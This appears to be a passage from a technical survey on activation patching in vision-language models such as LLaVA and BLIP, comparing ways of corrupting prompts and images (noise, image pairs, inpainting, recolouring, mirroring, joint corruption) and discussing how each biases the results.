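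This is useful as an editing method, but it is weak evidence about where LLaVA stores facts. The search for z accepts any output that produces the right answer, whatever the layer did before. A successful edit therefore shows that changing the layer's output at that position can change the answer. Basu and colleagues also found that edits to middle and late layers partly worked, although patching had not identified those layers as important. Edits to early layers worked better, which suggests that those layers have more influence at those words.

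### Restoring the fact or restoring the words

A more basic objection is that patching early layers may simply undo the replacement. In the Space Needle example, the runs differ only in that "Taj Mahal" has replaced "this building". Copying the original embeddings back into those positions before the first layer would make the corrupted run identical to the clean run. The restoration score would be 1, but only because the patch had restored the original question. Copying the full state at those positions after the first layer would do nearly the same, because the wrong words would have had only one layer in which to affect other positions. Patching the replaced words in early layers would therefore produce high scores regardless of where the model retrieves the fact.

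Basu and colleagues copied the outputs of individual MLP and attention layers instead of the full state. This weakens the objection, because the embedding of "Taj Mahal" stays in the residual stream. Still, an early MLP output may carry much of a word's identity. In their experiment on facts, Zhang and Nanda disregarded large effects in the first three layers because GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly affects the output on any task. If LLaVA's early layers behave similarly, restoring one layer's output could partly restore the words.

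Basu and colleagues replaced words in the prompts of both LLaVA and Vicuna, so undoing the replacement cannot by itself explain the difference between the two models. But the patch had to restore different information in each. Vicuna had no picture, so the patch had to restore the identity of the building. LLaVA still had a clean picture of the Space Needle, so restoring the reference to it may have been enough. In that case, the early effect in LLaVA could show where the model processes the words "this building", before it retrieves the fact itself.

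Other evidence fits this explanation. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) added noise to the image tokens of three LLaVA-style models and used gradients to estimate each layer's effect. The underlying language models used early layers at the entity's name and later layers at the final position, but the LLaVA-style models used only the later layers. Venhoff and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from the models' internal states. The classifiers performed poorly on early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late layers, so the models seem to recognise the object too late for early layers to retrieve facts about it.

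Venhoff and colleagues then copied early MLP outputs from the language models into the LLaVA-style models, on questions that only the language models had answered correctly. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they chose the positions at random. The result is hard to explain if LLaVA already retrieves these facts in its early layers. This may not apply to all vision-language models, since Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both early and late layers.

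*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) found a similar order by blocking attention between parts of the input. Lower layers passed general features of the picture to the question, and middle layers passed information about specific objects. Both studies make the objection more plausible, but they don't test it directly because neither replaced words in the prompt.

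A direct test would take the restored activations from a run with a different picture:

1. Show the model the Eiffel Tower, ask "Which city is this building located in?" and save the early MLP outputs at "this building".
2. Show it the Space Needle, and replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal".
3. Copy the saved outputs into this second run at the replaced words.

If the answer becomes "Seattle", the patch has restored the instruction to look at the picture, since the saved outputs came from a run without the Space Needle. If the answer becomes "Paris", the early outputs carried the building's identity. If it stays "Agra", the patch was too weak to show either. No one appears to have published this test.

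A simpler check is to patch words that are the same in both prompts. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of language models, separates positions where the tokens differ from positions where they match, and measures the effect of each group. In the Space Needle example, the words "located in" come after the replacement and are the same in both prompts. Patching them cannot restore the words "this building" themselves, so a high score there means information affected by the change has reached those positions.

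### Matching token lengths

Patching usually copies a state from one position to the same position in another run, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens. If "this building" has two tokens and its replacement has four, every later word moves two positions. The researcher would then overwrite one word's state with that of a different word, and the model might fail for that reason alone.

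Phrase lengths have to be compared in tokens rather than words, and separately for each model, because models split text into tokens differently. Two phrases with the same number of tokens in LLaVA may have different numbers in BLIP. Golovanevsky and colleagues matched the token lengths of the answer options. Basu and colleagues describe replacing one set of token IDs with another, but do not explain what they did when the phrases differed in token length.

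The safest check is to tokenise both prompts, including the template around the question, and compare them token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* does this and excludes pairs of unequal length. It also limits patching to prompts corrupted by replacing or misspelling words, because deleting words or adding distracting text changes the length. For a visual question, the two prompts should differ only in the words the researcher meant to change.

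Excluding pairs can bias the sample. Names of landmarks and people often take several tokens, so a strict filter on token length may leave mostly short, common words. It helps to report how many pairs the filter removed. Rewording the clean question can save some pairs. For example, if a landmark's name has more tokens than "this building", the clean question could say "this famous old building" instead. The researcher then has to confirm that the model still answers the reworded question correctly.

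Another solution is to patch only the final position, as Lietzow and colleagues did. Every prompt has a final position, so the prompts can differ in length. But this method can miss components that act earlier in the sequence, as Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge. In PaliGemma, it could miss effects at the image positions.

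## Corrupting the image

Corrupting the image avoids the problem of matching token lengths, because two images of the same size produce the same number of visual tokens. (Size matters in the Qwen models, where larger images produce more tokens.) However, it is hard to change only one thing in an image. A researcher can replace "puppy" with "goat" in a sentence and leave the other words alone, but a photograph has no separate unit for the puppy. The earliest method avoided this problem by corrupting the whole image.

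### Multiplying the image by noise

Palit and colleagues built the first activation patching tool for a vision-language model. They corrupted the image after BLIP's image encoder had processed it. For each picture, they drew noise from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation ν, and multiplied all 577 image vectors by it. They then restored clean states one at a time, at every layer and word in both the question encoder and the decoder.

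To choose the noise level ν, Palit and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 colour questions, with 10 draws of noise per question. The restoration score, averaged over all layers and words, fell as the noise grew, and a few values of ν gave negative scores. They chose 5 as a compromise between noise so weak that patching is trivial and noise so strong that patching cannot restore the answer.

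With this setting, almost all of the effect appeared near the end of the network. The question encoder and the decoder have 12 layers each, numbered 0 to 11. In the question encoder, only layer 11 had much effect, and its effect appeared at every word. In the decoder, the effect was concentrated in layers 9 to 11. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process the picture and the question separately until the last layer, or that the final layers might override earlier ones that still contribute weakly.

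BLIP's architecture suggests that later layers can override a patch. A patch at layer 3 restores one word's state, but the cross-attention in layers 4 to 11 reads the corrupted image and adds the results to that state. Self-attention also spreads content from the other words, which remain corrupted. Layer 11 is the last to read the image, so nothing in the encoder can overwrite a patch to its output. The decoder has a similar problem, because its layers read the corrupted output of the question encoder.

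Invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that each of the 12 layers adds 1 to the evidence for the right answer when it reads the clean image, and that the model answers correctly if the total is above 0. Now let the noise multiply each contribution by −4, which is one standard deviation below the mean when ν is 5. A patch at layer l restores the first l + 1 contributions, and the remaining 11 − l layers still read the corrupted image:

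total = (l + 1) − 4 × (11 − l)

At layer 8, the total is 9 − 12 = −3, so the answer is wrong. At layer 9, the total is 10 − 8 = 2, so the answer is right. All 12 layers use the image equally in this example, but only patches at layers 9 to 11 restore the right answer. An effect confined to late layers is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the image in earlier layers.

### Noise in a 2026 study of hallucination

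Researchers still use noise, as in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), which investigates why models report objects that are not in the picture. It covers Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two sizes of InternVL3, another open model family. The questions come from the adversarial version of POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present. This version asks about absent objects that often occur alongside the ones shown. The models hallucinated at rates of 12.6% to 15.9%.

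The study added noise of three standard deviations, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then restored one attention or MLP block at a time on 1,000 questions per model. It compared each block's effect on questions the model had answered correctly with its effect on questions where the model had hallucinated.

In each model, between 26 and 48 blocks had clearly different effects on correct answers and hallucinations. The study calls the blocks with a larger effect on correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and these were mainly in the middle and late layers. The blocks with a larger effect on hallucinations formed the hallucination pathway, and these were mainly in early layers and at both ends of the network.

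The effects of the grounding blocks also changed direction. On correct answers, 61–83% of their individual effects favoured the right answer, but on hallucinations only 21–33% did. The study concludes that these blocks carry different information when the model hallucinates. However, some of this reversal follows from the method. When the model hallucinates, its clean run ends in the wrong answer, so restoring a state that contributed to that answer should push the corrupted run towards it.

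The study also scaled down the outputs of the hallucination blocks while the models processed unaltered pictures. This test provides stronger evidence because it did not involve noise. On 400 held-out questions, it reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76% and accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Scaling down randomly chosen blocks did not consistently reduce hallucinations, and switching off the grounding blocks reduced accuracy to chance.

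The smallest reduction, 40%, was in LLaVA, where the hallucination rate fell from 5% to 3%. If half of the 400 questions were about absent objects, as in the set used for tuning, the number of hallucinations fell from ten to six. Scaling down all 30 of LLaVA's hallucination blocks lowered accuracy by 9 points, so the study scaled down only the ten strongest.

The same settings worked less consistently on AMBER, a benchmark with several types of hallucination. They reduced errors about relations between objects by 36–47% in three of the five models. For errors about attributes such as colour, only two models improved meaningfully, by 17% and 23%. The blocks found with noise therefore seem to matter more for some visual errors than for others.

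### Semantic image pairs

Noise removes the object, its colour and its surroundings together, so it cannot isolate one property. Golovanevsky and colleagues wanted an image equivalent of replacing a single word, so they introduced semantic image pairs (SIP), in which the clean and corrupted images both look natural and differ in one labelled property. They built the pairs from three existing datasets.

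| Dataset | Contents | Example of a pair | Source of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | More than 48,000 image–text pairs labelled by subject, verb and object | Puppy or goat lying on grass | Supplied by the dataset |
| MIT-States | More than 53,000 images, with 245 kinds of object and 115 attributes | Modern or ancient building | Another state from the same category |
| FER-2013 | 35,887 greyscale faces, each 48 by 48 pixels | Happy or angry face | An emotion from an opposing group |

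MIT-States took the most preparation. Golovanevsky and colleagues sorted its states into colour, shape and texture, and took each alternative from the same category as the correct answer. They grouped words with similar meanings, such as "huge" and "large". They also compared numerical representations of the words to rule out alternatives too close in meaning to the correct answer, since these might also describe the picture.

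Besides the background, the labels leave the identity of the person or building uncontrolled. FER-2013 is labelled by emotion, so the happy face and the angry face can belong to different people. The modern and ancient images likewise show different buildings.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also tried creating the second image from the first. They used Stable Diffusion 2 to redraw a masked area to fit a prompt, a technique called inpainting. The mask covered the subject, verb or object to change, and the prompt was "a picture of" followed by the new subject, verb and object. They set the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the result, to 8 and the DDIM scheduler, which generates the image in steps, to 120.

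One such edit moved a man from sand to a chair. The generator worked best with simple words, such as "grass" instead of "meadow". The quality varied, and the generator sometimes introduced faults such as extra fingers. Generated images need inspection before they go into a pair, because these faults are also differences between the two runs.

### Do pairs give better results than noise?

Golovanevsky and colleagues compared pairs and noise under the same patching procedure. Early and middle MLP layers mattered in both BLIP and LLaVA when they used pairs, but only the last MLP layer stood out when they used noise. They concluded that pairs are more reliable, partly because earlier studies of language models had also found middle layers important.

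That agreement is weak support, partly because much of the earlier work studied text-only models. One of the main studies cited, by Meng and colleagues, also used Gaussian noise, and in Zhang and Nanda's comparison noise gave a higher middle-layer peak than word replacement did. So it is inconsistent to treat this peak as the correct result while using it to argue against noise.

Other evidence for pairs is more convincing. The patterns resembled those from replacing words in the prompt, although the similarity could come from the question format, since both experiments asked the model to choose between two named options. The inpainted images also gave patterns close to those from the original photographs, which suggests that the uncontrolled backgrounds in SVO-Probes did not produce the main result, at least at the level of whole layers.

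The difference between pairs and noise could also come from the strength of the corruption. In the invented example above, suppose a photograph of a goat multiplies each contribution by −1, whereas noise multiplied it by −4. The total after a patch at layer l becomes (l + 1) − (11 − l), which is positive from layer 6 onwards. The same model now seems to depend on the image from the middle layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched the outputs of separate modules, so these numbers do not apply directly, but strong noise could also outweigh the effect of an early patch in their experiment.

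Patching with noised images can sometimes identify earlier components. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* found that the strongest grounding block in Llama-3.2-Vision was the cross-attention in layer 3 of 40. Although that study used different models, added its noise instead of multiplying by it, and selected blocks by comparing two groups of answers, its results make it doubtful that noise always hides the components before the last layer.

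A fairer comparison would adjust the noise until it lowered the logit difference by as much as the image pair did, and then compare the layers. Palit and colleagues published a sweep of noise strengths, but they averaged it over all layers, so it doesn't show whether the peak moves with the strength of the noise. If weaker noise moved the peak to the middle layers, the strength of the corruption would explain much of the disagreement.

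Better reasons to prefer pairs are that a second photograph supplies a specific wrong answer for the logit difference and is the kind of input the model was trained on. As in text experiments, noise can produce internal states unlike those from any ordinary input, and Salazar and colleagues found that noise or blank images can make a model compute the answer in a different way.

### Editing one region of a photograph

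Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, objected that both retrieved pairs and images made with Stable Diffusion can change the background or the main object. They edited only the region that the question was about. Their 12,647 yes/no questions came from GQA, a large dataset whose images have labels for objects, attributes and relations. They created each corrupted image as follows:

1. GPT-4o rewrote the question with one change. "Is the chair made of wood?" became "Is the chair made of metal?" Wang and colleagues checked the rewritten questions and removed fewer than 1%.
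2. A bounding box from the dataset or an object detector located the region, and a segmentation model, SAM, traced its outline.
3. An image editor, PowerPaint, redrew that region to match the new question.
4. Wang and colleagues inspected the images and discarded about 10%, either because the edit had failed or because it had changed something else.
5. They kept an example only if the model answered correctly on the original image and no longer gave that answer on the edited one.

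The final step ensures that there is an effect to restore. It also means that the results apply to edits that changed the model's answer, and that each model can end up with a different set of images.

To check how much else had changed, Wang and colleagues compared each altered picture with its original using LLaVA's image encoder. A cosine similarity of 1 means the encoder's overall vectors for the two pictures point in the same direction.

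| Change to the picture | Colour questions | Indoor-object questions | Action questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, weakest setting | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian noise, strongest setting | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Redrawing the whole picture | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Editing one region | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Editing one region scored highest for all three types of question, but weak noise scored close to it. The score measures only the size of a change, so it cannot show whether the right thing changed. The comparison also omits pairs of separate photographs, so it does not directly test the images that Golovanevsky and colleagues mainly used.

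Wang and colleagues used their edited images to study LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, a later model in the BLIP family. Patching the image positions had the largest effect in layers 0 to 5. Visual and textual information combined in layers 6 to 15, and the question positions mattered more after that. Information about objects reached the text around layers 5 to 10, earlier than information about attributes and relations, which reached it around layers 9 to 15. At the last position, attention had its largest effect at layer 16 in LLaVA and layer 13 in InstructBLIP, and the MLPs had theirs later, at layers 18 and 23 respectively.

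These effects measure only the change in the correct answer's logit. A patch that raised the logits of "yes" and "no" equally would therefore look helpful without making the correct answer more likely. Using the logit difference between the two answers would avoid this problem.

The study also identified individual attention heads, but by masking. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5% in LLaVA and from 87.0% to 91.7% in InstructBLIP. These gains support the choice of heads but provide little evidence about the quality of the edited images, because the masking used the original images.

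### Recoloured and resized objects

When the question is about colour, a researcher can recolour the object without generating new content. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) did this for its dataset, Visual CounterFact, which contains familiar objects whose colours or sizes contradict general knowledge, such as a blue strawberry.

Some of the objects came from a survey in which people listed the typical features of objects. An object qualified if at least 30% of participants named a particular colour, which gave 190 objects. GPT-4o suggested typical colours for other objects, bringing the total to 622. The researchers then searched for photographs of each object on a white background, and GPT-4o rated three candidates for correctness and realism, which left 575 objects.

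They asked LLaVA-NeXT for the object's usual colour and picked the new colour at random from the five common colours the model ranked least likely. They excluded colours that looked too similar to the original, such as orange for a red object. They used SAM2, a segmentation model, to separate the object from the background, then changed only the object's hue. Keeping its saturation and brightness preserved texture and shading. They wrote rules by hand for grey and black objects, which have almost no hue to change.

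The reversed size comparisons pair objects that differ at least tenfold in real size, with the smaller object shown at 250 by 250 pixels and the larger at 80 by 80. Both stand on the same dashed line so that the one shown smaller does not look farther away. The dataset has 575 original and 575 recoloured images, plus 877 original and 877 reversed size comparisons.

Three models answered 82–84% of colour questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" correctly for the recoloured images, compared with 82–87% for the originals. Recolouring therefore seems to do little damage to recognition.

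The study examined predictions at intermediate layers and steered the models' answers, but did not use activation patching. However, each original image and its recoloured version could serve as a pair for patching. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patched between images of this kind in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL. Replacing the hidden states for the whole sequence at one layer changed the answer from the altered colour to the usual one.

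This flip does little to show where the models process colour. If the question is the same in both runs, replacing every state at one layer makes all later layers repeat the run on the standard image. The answer must then match that run, whichever layer the researcher chooses. To locate the information, the researcher must patch only some positions or components.

Objects with a typical colour create another problem. In a photograph of a red strawberry, both the picture and general knowledge support the answer "red". If the strawberry is recoloured blue and a patch restores "red", the patch might have restored either kind of information. A researcher interested only in colour perception could compare a blue strawberry with a green one, or use an object with no typical colour, such as a mug. Lietzow and colleagues needed the picture to conflict with general knowledge, so they kept the recoloured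 picture fixed and changed the question.

### Mirrored photographs and drawn shapes

For questions about left and right, Salazar and colleagues mirrored natural images and swapped "left" and "right" in the correct answers. They kept only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, so either run can serve as the clean run. This rule is stricter than the one in *V-SEAM*, which requires only that the model no longer gives the original answer.

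Mirroring keeps the same objects, lighting and background, but moves almost everything. The visual token that covered the dog may now cover the sofa, so patching a single image position transfers information about a different part of the scene. Patching all image positions together avoids this mismatch. Another option is to patch larger regions. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes earlier work in which swapping the left and right regions of the visual tokens with those from a counterfactual image reversed the models' answers.

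Drawn shapes allow much more control. Salazar and colleagues placed coloured shapes on a white three-by-three grid, choosing from six shapes and six colours. To corrupt the image for object recognition, they changed the shape but kept its colour and position. For location, they moved the shape. For spatial relations, they kept one shape in the centre and moved the other. Qwen3-VL-4B answered all 400 questions of each type correctly, but scored about 25% without the image, so its performance depended on the image.

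In drawn scenes, the researcher also knows exactly where each object is. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) swapped the positions of objects in scenes containing two or three objects. It compared patching all visual tokens with patching only those inside the objects' bounding boxes, or only those in the rows or columns through the objects. This comparison can show whether the relevant information stays near the objects or spreads across the picture.

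### Realism, background control and cost

| Method | Realism | Control over background | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Unlike any natural image | Disturbs the background too | Very low |
| Two photographs | High | Weak | Low if a labelled dataset exists |
| Inpainting | Usually high, with some visible faults | Good if the edit stays inside the mask | Image generation and inspection |
| Recolouring | Natural texture, sometimes an implausible colour | Very good | Segmentation and a simple colour change |
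| Mirroring | High, except for details such as writing | Same content in new positions | Almost none |
| Drawn shapes | Low | Complete | Very low |

The ratings for background control apply to the pixels. Because the vision encoder mixes information across patches, even recolouring a strawberry on a white background can change visual tokens that cover only the background.

Using unrealistic images can change the result. Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B where an object was in the picture, then replaced the states at all the question's words with those from the paired image. This changed the answer to match the paired image 89.9% of the time with natural photographs, but never with drawn shapes. Natural scenes contain other objects, so the model may first have to find the one in the question. The researchers also made the pairs differently, moving the shapes but mirroring the photographs.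 Drawn shapes are useful for testing code and a hypothesis, but claims about photographs should be tested on real ones.

The work needed to generate usable images depends heavily on which property is being changed. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Google's Gemini to create altered pictures and reports acceptance rates of 88.9% for colour and 90.2% for shape, but only 38.5% for spatial relations and 36.4% for counting. At those rates, 500 usable images would take about 560 attempts for colour and about 1,300 for spatial relations, and someone has to check every result. Swapping left and right takes much less work, because existing photographs can be mirrored.

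## Corrupting the image and the prompt together

NOTICE, Golovanevsky and colleagues' method, can corrupt the image using image pairs or the prompt using word replacement, but it changes only one of them in each corrupted run. Most other patching studies of vision-language models also change one input at a time. This shows which components depend on each input, but the image and prompt may no longer match.

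### Contradictions from changing one input

Suppose a photograph shows a puppy on grass, and the prompt is "What is the puppy lying on?" A researcher swaps in a photograph of a goat on sand and keeps the question. The question now refers to an animal that is not there. Any difference from the clean run includes the model's handling of this mismatch, so patching may find heads that settle conflicts between picture and text instead of heads that recognise grass. Changing the question to "What is the goat lying on?" as well removes the contradiction. (The image pairs in NOTICE mostly avoid the problem, because a question that offers both "puppy" and "goat" fits either photograph.)

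Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025) found in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* that a linear classifier could detect a conflict between the image and the text from the intermediate layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Changing only the image or only the prompt can therefore introduce a conflict signal as well as change the property under study.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, looked for the attention heads involved when a model accepts a false premise about an image. They kept the image fixed and ran each model on a neutral question and on one that presupposed something false about the picture. They then copied each head's output from the neutral run into the false-premise run, on 256 examples in each of five models. Some heads made the model more likely to accept the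 false premise, and others made it less likely. On held-out questions about objects, switching off the heads that made it more likely cut the rate of false answers from 44.4% to 22.4% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL. Switching off the same number of random heads made little difference.

These heads may not deal only with conflicts. Jiang and colleagues also built a version that switches the heads off only when a classifier detects a conflict. On ordinary questions, accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points in three models, but it fell by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA. Either the classifier wrongly detected conflicts, or the heads have other functions in those two models.

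Lietzow and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a contrast can isolate heads of this kind. They used "here" and "usually" questions about recoloured objects to identify 2.5–4.8% of heads. Switching these heads off changed 68–96% of answers to the "usually" question from the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of answers to the "here" question. The models therefore hardly relied on these heads to report the colour in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues were looking for these heads, but a researcher studying colour recognition could find them by accident.

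Models also differ in whether they follow the image or the text when the two conflict. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (2026) introduced CLEVR-CONFLICT, a dataset in which a written statement contradicts the image. LLaVA-v1.6, another name for LLaVA-NeXT, followed the image in 9.2% of conflicts, and Qwen2.5-VL did so in 80.7%. Suppose the prompt says the mug is red and the researcher repaints the mug blue. At those rates, LLaVA would usually still answer "red", so the image corruption would fail. If the researcher changed the statement instead, Qwen would usually keep its original answer. A filter that keeps only pairs with a changed answer would then select the unusual cases in each model.

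The same study replaced MLP outputs in the layers where each model's answer becomes fixed. This flipped the answer in 73.3% of the cases where Qwen had followed the text and 23.4% of the cases where LLaVA had. The MLPs favoured the language-based answer only when conflicting text was present. Corrupting only the image or only the prompt could therefore give an MLP a high score for an effect it does not have when the two agree.

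These preferences can change with the dataset, even for the same model. LLaVA-NeXT accepted the false premise in 44% of Jiang and colleagues' object questions and 95% of questions from another dataset they tested. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models mismatched images and captions and asked them to report one or the other. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption than when reporting the image, while Qwen2.5-VL was mostly balanced.

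### Conflicts with the model's memory

An image can contradict a model's general knowledge even when the prompt asserts nothing. For example, a model shown a blue banana and asked its colour may answer "yellow". *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (April 2026) tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to determine whether they fail to detect the blue or detect it and answer "yellow" anyway.

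Classifiers could read the colour from the hidden states a tenth of the way through every network, with an AUC above 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They did about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". Across the seven smaller models, success correlated strongly with the final gap between the two answers' logits (0.85) and only weakly with how far the change of colour had moved the hidden states (0.20). The study concludes that the models usually detect the colour and fail when weighing it against stored knowledge.

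It then copied states at one layer from a run on an image of a yellow banana into the run on the blue one, for 100 images in each of nine models.

| Positions replaced | Answers changed from the pictured colour to the usual one |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 60–84% |
| Image positions | 51–84% |
| Text positions | 0–2% |
| Last position | 0–1% |

Replacing only the text positions probably fails because later layers can still get information about the blue banana from the image positions. No answer changed in the opposite direction, which the study presents as evidence that the layer's influence is one-way. But this result would be expected from the design alone, because in the yellow-banana run both the picture and general knowledge support "yellow".

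Joint corruption would not remove this conflict, because one side of it comes from training. Using an object with no typical colour would.

### The cost of joint corruption

In the toy model from earlier, the logit difference is a + b + 2ab. Head A carries the image fact a, head B carries the prompt fact b, and component C carries the shared term 2ab. The logit difference is 4 in the clean run and 0 when both inputs are corrupted.

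| Component patched | LD after denoising | Denoising score | LD after noising | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| A and B together | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Restoring A alone recovers 1 point of 4, because the shared term still lacks the prompt fact. Corrupting A alone in the clean run removes 3 points, because it also removes the shared term. A researcher who keeps only heads scoring above 0.3 would keep both heads after noising and neither after denoising. Patching pairs of heads solves this problem in the toy model, but LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, which make more than 500,000 pairs.

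Averaging the two directions gives each head 2 points, for a total of 4. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result. It splits the shared 2 points equally by convention, so the equal shares are not evidence that the heads matter equally.

Joint corruption also hides which input each head depends on, because A and B now have identical scores. In LLaVA, it also removes the guaranteed zeros at the image positions, which are a useful check on the code.

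Researchers can often avoid the contradiction more easily by changing something in the image that the prompt does not mention. In the puppy example, the researcher could move the same puppy from grass to sand and keep the question unchanged. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) designed their images this way for Qwen2-VL-7B in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. The prompt described one of two objects and left the other for the model to name, as in "This is an image with a red square and a".

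One contrast swapped the positions of the two objects, and another replaced the unnamed object with a different one. The prompt stayed true in both. Patching heads at the last position, with 50 samples per contrast, gave two separate groups. The swap identified heads in layers 18–21 that track where the unnamed object is, and the replacement identified heads in layers 21–27 that retrieve its features. Corrupting the image and the prompt together would probably have mixed the two groups.

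### All four combinations

A researcher who wants to know how the inputs combine can run each image with each prompt. In the toy model, the four logit differences are:

| | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 4 | 1 |
| Altered image | 1 | 0 |

The interaction between the inputs is

LD(both original) − LD(image altered) − LD(prompt altered) + LD(both altered) = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2

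Equivalently, altering the image causes a drop of 3 points with the original prompt and 1 point with the altered prompt, a difference of 2. If the inputs contributed independently, the interaction would be 0. All four cells must use the same two answer tokens.

The interaction between the inputs differs from the interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure between a component and the rest of the network. Under image corruption, head A's component interaction is 0 although the inputs interact. A component can also interact with the rest of the network when the inputs do not interact. Suppose two heads, A1 and A2, must both carry the image fact, and the logit difference is b + 2(a1 × a2). The four cells are 3, 1, 2 and 0, so the inputs do not interact. But under image corruption, noising A1 lowers the logit difference by 2, while denoising it recovers nothing.

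The result also depends on the unit of measurement. If the two answers' probabilities sum to 1, the toy model's logit differences become probabilities of 0.98, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.50, and the interaction shrinks to 0.02. Logit differences of 4, 2, 2 and 0 have no interaction, but converting them to probabilities gives an interaction of −0.28. Researchers should decide on the measure before calculating the interaction.

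Filling in the table can also expose a bad joint corruption. For example, the clean image might show a red mug beside a blue plate, and the corrupted image might swap their colours. The clean question asks for the colour of the mug, and the corrupted question asks for the colour of the plate. Changing either the image or the question changes the answer from "red" to "blue", but changing both gives "red" again. Each corruption works on its own, but together they leave no difference in the answer for a patch to restore.

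If the prompt names what the image shows, two of the four cells pair an image with a prompt that contradicts it. The interaction then includes the model's response to the contradiction as well as its normal way of combining the inputs. Prompts that fit both images avoid this.

The extra cells are particularly useful when the answer depends on the combination of image and prompt. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) built 57 pairs that change one item in the prompt and 60 that change the image. Each image and each prompt is harmless alone. With a photograph of a railing at the edge of a drop, the question "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe, but changing "behind" to "beyond" makes it unsafe.

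Each pair covers only two of the four combinations of image and prompt. A model that treated "beyond" as dangerous in any setting would pass this test, and patching might find heads that react to the word alone. Asking both questions about a railing on level ground would reveal the problem.

Lietzow and colleagues measured accuracy for all four combinations of image and prompt, but used only the two with the recoloured image for patching. Recolouring the object lowered accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points when the question was about the picture, and by 40.0 to 77.4 points when it was about the object's usual colour. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula because the correct answer changes between combinations.

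### Interactions across many examples

The same calculation works for a whole dataset. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced a method that removes the interaction from a model's predictions and keeps only the separate contributions of image and text. As *MultiViz* (2022) writes it, the interaction part of a prediction is

prediction − average over images − average over texts + overall average

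For the toy model's clean cell, this is 4 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 0.5, a quarter of the interaction of 2. Hessel and Lee tested seven classification tasks, and on many of them removing this part hardly reduced performance. A task can therefore seem to require combining the image and text when the model mostly adds up separate clues from each, so it helps to measure the interaction before patching.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, varied both inputs in finer steps. They used 2,765 examples in which a text passage and an image supported different answers, such as a passage describing a grey sky and a photograph of a blue one. They crossed six levels of image blur with six levels of text noise, which replaced anywhere from none to all of the passage's words. They measured only the answers of four models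 and did no patching.

Barua and colleagues predicted the log-odds between the two answers as

log-odds = β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence + prior preference

They estimated the text evidence and the image evidence by giving the model each input alone, then fitted the weights β_T and β_V on the 11 conditions with at most one input degraded. They used the fitted formula to predict results on new examples in the 25 conditions with both inputs degraded. It explained 80–86% of the variance in three models and 69% in Gemma3. Adding the product of text and image evidence as a term raised the explained variance by at most 0.1 percentage points.

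In this task, the effects of corrupting each input separately largely predict the effect of corrupting both. That may not hold for the picture of a red mug and a blue plate, because the picture doesn't support an answer until the question names an object. In Barua and colleagues' examples, the question never changes, and the passage and the image each support a complete answer.

The results also help explain why the preference for text or image varies so much. On undegraded inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. Qwen3.5 weighted text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as heavily as images, but still favored the text on one of the three datasets.

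### Patching studies that change both inputs

Very few patching studies corrupt both inputs. Basu and colleagues corrupted both with noise and could not recover the answer. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example without noise. It compares the components that three models use for the same task presented as a picture and as text.

Each example was paired with another drawn at random from the same task, with a different answer. In the counting task, the first question might be how many trees are in one picture and the second how many bananas are in a different picture, so both the image and the prompt change. Both can also change when the question is about the colour of an object in a given position. In the arithmetic task, the question is always the same and only the image changes.

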